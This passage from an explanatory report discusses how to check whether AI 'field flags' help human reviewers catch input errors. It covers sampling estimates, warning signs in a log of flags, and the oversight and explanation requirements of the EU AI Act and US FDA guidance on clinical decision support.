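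A larger sample narrows the range. With 20 errors in 2,000 fields, the estimate is still 170, but the interval is about 105 to 260. At five minutes per check, checking 2,000 fields takes about 167 hours, compared with 42 for 500, so most teams would do better to check a few fields every week and combine the results over several months. If 500 checks found no errors, about 100 could still remain, so the result would not prove that the flags work.

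These intervals assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster in the same files, taking no more than one field from each file helps. The sample must also be random, or the calculation has to correct for how the fields were chosen. Suppose a team deliberately oversamples prior-admissions entries, checking 100 of the 900 unflagged ones and finding eight errors, then checks 400 of the other 16,100 unflagged fields and finds two. Scaling up each group separately gives estimates of 72 and about 80 errors, or roughly 150 in total. Applying the combined rate of ten errors in 500 checks to all 17,000 fields would give an estimate of 340.

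The person checking the sample should be as thorough as a reviewer who sees a flag, and should have the same documents. Even then, the estimate covers only errors in recorded values, not omissions such as an undeclared job.

### Signs of failure in use

Tests with planted errors can show before launch whether the flags work, but conditions change afterwards. A log of flags, checks, corrections and decisions can reveal several problems:

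- **The same fields get flags in every case.** The model may respond to all cases in much the same way, as a logistic regression does, or the scaling may favour one field. A fixed checklist would then do the same job.
- **Corrections never change a decision.** The flags may be finding errors too small to matter, or errors in cases far from the decision threshold. A run of 60 corrections without a changed decision is only moderately strong evidence, because up to about 5% of corrections could still change one.
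- **Reviewers dismiss flags within seconds.** A caseworker cannot open and read a pay stub in three seconds. Quick dismissals may mean that the flags are usually wrong, or that staff are clearing the screen, as some in Virginia did by typing "N/A".
- **The flags shift after retraining.** If the number of flags changes while the model's decisions stay much the same, the scale of the scores has probably changed. Running both versions on the same old records before the switch would reveal this.
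- **The random sample contains more errors than before.** A fault in another system may be filling a field with wrong values, such as the false zeros in Allegheny County.

A reviewer who sees one case at a time will miss most of these patterns. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who monitor the system over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain it, and people who enforce legal and contractual obligations. They warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. Whoever reads the log therefore needs the authority to change the review threshold or switch the flags off.

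### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions about public benefits and university admissions. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A hospital's deterioration model would usually belong to the second group.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

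- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These requirements do not apply yet. An EU regulation adopted in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

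Field flags alone would not satisfy Article 14. They might help reviewers detect anomalies or interpret an output, but they do not give anyone the power to override or stop the system. They could also increase automation bias, because a reviewer may follow the flags and ignore everything else. The procedure above covers more of the requirements if the hospital or agency also trains its reviewers and lets them overrule the model.

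It is still uncertain how regulators will judge compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. This is a fair concern for field flags, because the hospital or agency largely controls the workload and instructions that make reviewers skip unflagged fields.

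Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role in the decision and its main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

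Article 86 already applies. It has no separate start date, so it follows the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, which the 2026 changes left in place (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Its effect before December 2027 is less clear, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

A list of flags would not be an adequate explanation either. It would show a refused applicant that the model responds strongly to rent, but not why the agency refused the application or what part the model played. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A list of the values the agency used would be more helpful for this, because the applicant may be the only person who can see that one is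 wrong.

### What the US guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the law on which software for health professionals is exempt. The guidance is not binding.

The full text of the FDA guidance, dated 29 January and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists four conditions for exemption. The fourth, which is the most relevant to field flags, is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. For this, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs and their quality requirements, describing in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm, and showing relevant facts about the patient, including "missing,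 corrupted, or unexpected input data values".

A gradient flag does not identify such values. Range checks and estimates of how suspicious a value is come closer to what the FDA recommends, but the software would still need a description of the algorithm and its validation.

Even a complete explanation would probably not exempt a deterioration alert. The FDA considers professionals unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, so time-critical software fails the fourth condition. Its examples of software that remains a device include software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours and software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. The boundary is uncertain for slower decisions because the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways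 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

If the software fails a condition, the FDA can regulate it as a device, but the failure does not ban it. The FDA's description of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The mammography readers made the same mistake with unmarked cancers.
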